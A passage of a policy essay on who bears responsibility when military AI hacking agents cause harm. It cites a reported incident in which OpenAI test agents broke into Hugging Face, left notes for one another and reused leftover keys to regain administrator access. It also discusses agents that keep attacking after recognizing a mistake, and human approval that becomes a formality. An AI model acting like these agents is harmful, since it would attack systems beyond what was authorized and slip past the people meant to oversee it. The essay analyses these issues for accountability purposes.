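| State | The risks in its own requirements | Funding, testing rules and whether to have the tool at all | The whole program |

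The accidents bear mainly on whether harm was foreseeable. Before the summer of 2026, a developer could perhaps have argued that nobody expected this. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* describes how even one of the outside investigators assumed that early reports of agents "leaving notes" for each other might be garbled. But OpenAI has since called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot" for the world. A company that supplies a similar model for hacking after that can't say the risk was unknown, and neither can a contractor or an army, since the break-in was in the news.

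The contractor's position is weak on all three counts. It builds the scaffolding, which seems to strongly affect how a model behaves, and it knows the product is for attack. But the Army required "minimal human oversight", so a contractor that added an approval step before every action might lose the order. The state therefore shares the blame for harm that an approval step would have prevented.

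A commander may have less control than the chain of command suggests. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports an experiment in which 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with an AI agent. The researchers randomly assigned the agent an option to favor, and the analysts went along with it 86 percent of the time. The study concerned questions with more than one reasonable answer, and a decision to strike is much graver than a choice of statistical method. Still, an officer who approves an agent's proposed target in a few minutes may be adding little judgment. The officer is still responsible, but some of that responsibility should move to the people who designed an approval process likely to become a formality.

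Control can also fail when a person has the power to act but doesn't see why they should. The OpenAI staff who saw the June alert could have stopped the run. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced on July 23. The bill would require large developers to be technically able to throttle their systems. Such a switch would have helped in July only if someone had decided to use it, and it would not reach an agent on an isolated foreign network.

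### Three cases

Suppose an ECHOTRIBBLE agent shuts down a water utility on its way to a military server. The developer's responsibility depends heavily on how the contractor got the model.

A developer that waived its ban on intrusion approved this kind of operation, and it probably knew more than the Army about how the model fails. It might have had no way to intervene on a classified network, but that is a poor excuse if it knew that when it agreed. Its best defense would be that it had clearly warned the Army that the model sometimes keeps attacking after recognizing a mistake. If a commander had released the agent without limits despite that warning, most of the blame would shift to the commander.

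An "any lawful use" clause makes the developer's consent less specific, because the company agreed to a wide range of uses without considering this one, though it also chose not to ask how its model would be used. A developer that signs such a clause takes on some responsibility for the predictable uses, which clearly include autonomous hacking after the reports about ECHOTRIBBLE.

If the contractor used a hosted model in violation of the developer's terms, the developer would not have agreed to the use, and the contractor would deserve most of the blame, particularly if it hid what it was building. The Army would share the blame if it knew where the model came from or had avoided finding out.

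The developer could still be partly at fault, because it knew that customers misuse its models for hacking, as a Chinese group had done in 2025, and it could see the requests on its own servers. It would have done little wrong if it missed a carefully disguised project, but if its staff saw a clear warning and left the account open, it would be in roughly the same position as OpenAI's staff in June. The same would apply to a cloud company that sold access to the model and received the same warnings.

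**The developer released open weights.** The developer cannot control the model after release and has not agreed to any particular mission, so its responsibility comes almost entirely from the decision to release. Releasing the model could be careless if the company skipped tests for dangerous hacking ability, or if the model was far better at hacking than anything already available. If several similar models were available, withholding this one would probably not have prevented the harm to the utility.

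The contractor bears more responsibility in this case because it chose a model that no supplier monitors and may have trained away the model's refusals. It would have to do all the testing itself, including work that a hosted model's developer might have helped with. The Army could insist on seeing those tests before accepting the tool.

### What the courts may decide

According to Bot Mutiny, a nonprofit has sued OpenAI, claiming that the break-in at Hugging Face violated California hacking law. The case could help establish when a developer is liable for what its agents do.

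The OpenAI case may not settle much about responsibility in military use, because OpenAI built the models, ran the test and owned the servers, so there was no customer to share the blame. With ECHOTRIBBLE, the developer would blame the contractor, and the contractor would blame the Army.

Military contractors have some protection from lawsuits. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine helicopter crash, the US Supreme Court held that a supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers that the supplier knew about and the government didn't.

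The first condition could be a problem for ECHOTRIBBLE's supplier. The published requirements describe what the tool should achieve but give little detail on how, which would leave most design choices to the contractor. A more detailed statement of work could change that. The last condition gives the contractor a good reason to tell the Army in writing about every failure it sees in testing.

### Should companies supply models for offensive hacking?

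People who favor supplying the models point out that attack and defense need the same skill. After the break-in, Hugging Face joined OpenAI's program that gives trusted defenders access to its cyber models. A company that refused to build any hacking ability into its models would leave defenders worse off.

This is a strong argument for developing the skill, but not for supplying every product that uses it. Repairing a server doesn't require software that hides, copies itself and disables its host. Companies can give defenders access while refusing to support a tool like ECHOTRIBBLE. They already separate the two to some extent, but imperfectly, because a contractor can say it wants the model for testing its own network.

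A second argument is that adversaries won't wait. OpenAI expects attackers to deliberately build and use groups of agents like the one that formed in its tests. If American companies held back, the Army might face such tools without having any of its own. Critics can reply that an offensive agent does nothing to protect a water utility with no security staff, and that money spent on defense would help more. That is probably true for most utilities, but disabling an attacker's servers can also protect victims, and defense alone leaves the attacker free to try again. The argument supports having some offensive tools, but it is a much weaker case for running them with almost no oversight, since an adversary's recklessness doesn't make American tools more reliable.

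The Pentagon holds that elected governments, not companies, should decide how a country defends itself. This argument has less force when a company only declines to sell, because the government can still buy from someone else. Secrecy weakens it further, because voters can hold officials to account only for programs they know about, and most of what the public knows about ECHOTRIBBLE's purpose comes from a leak. A supporter could fairly answer that Congress oversees secret programs on voters' behalf.

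The main argument against supplying the models is damage to civilians, and the accidents give it more weight than it had a year ago. The best reply is that the alternatives could do more harm. Human hackers make mistakes too, a simple worm has no judgment, and a missile aimed at the same server room could kill everyone inside. A good model might tell a hospital from a barracks more reliably than any of these. If so, a developer that withheld its best model could make things worse by leaving the Army with a poorer one. But this depends on the model being better at avoiding the wrong targets, which the Army would have to show in tests, and on the agent replacing other attacks rather than adding to them. It might add to them, because cheap, quiet attacks are easier to order.

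Critics also worry that an adversary could capture or copy the tool. The 2017 WannaCry worm spread using a hacking method that the NSA is widely believed to have developed and then lost in a leak. A similar problem occurred on a small scale in the OpenAI tests, when agents late in the incident found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the package server. ECHOTRIBBLE's self-deletion is presumably meant to prevent capture and copying, but it might fail if the computer loses power before the deletion finishes.

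How much an adversary would gain by capturing an agent depends on the agent's design. If the agent relied on a hosted model, the adversary would get the surrounding software and perhaps the method of entry, but not the model. If it contained an open-weight model, the adversary would learn little about the model that wasn't already public. The worst case for the developer is a proprietary model that runs on the target device, because an adversary could keep and study it.

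Escalation is the hardest of these risks to judge. Supporters can argue that disabling a computer for an hour is milder than bombing it, so agents might let leaders respond without starting a wider war. That depends on the agent doing what leaders intended and on leaders knowing what it did. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken in. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe, and did not find evidence until July 20 that its own agents were probably the attackers. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists this delay among the main findings.

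OpenAI had the agents' records on its own computers. An army whose agent rarely transmits and then deletes itself would have less evidence of what it had done. If a foreign government accused the United States of shutting down a power station, American officials might sincerely deny it and be wrong, and that government would have little reason to believe the attack was an accident. A developer willing to support offensive hacking could reasonably insist on a reliable record of the agent's actions, even if that made the tool easier to detect.
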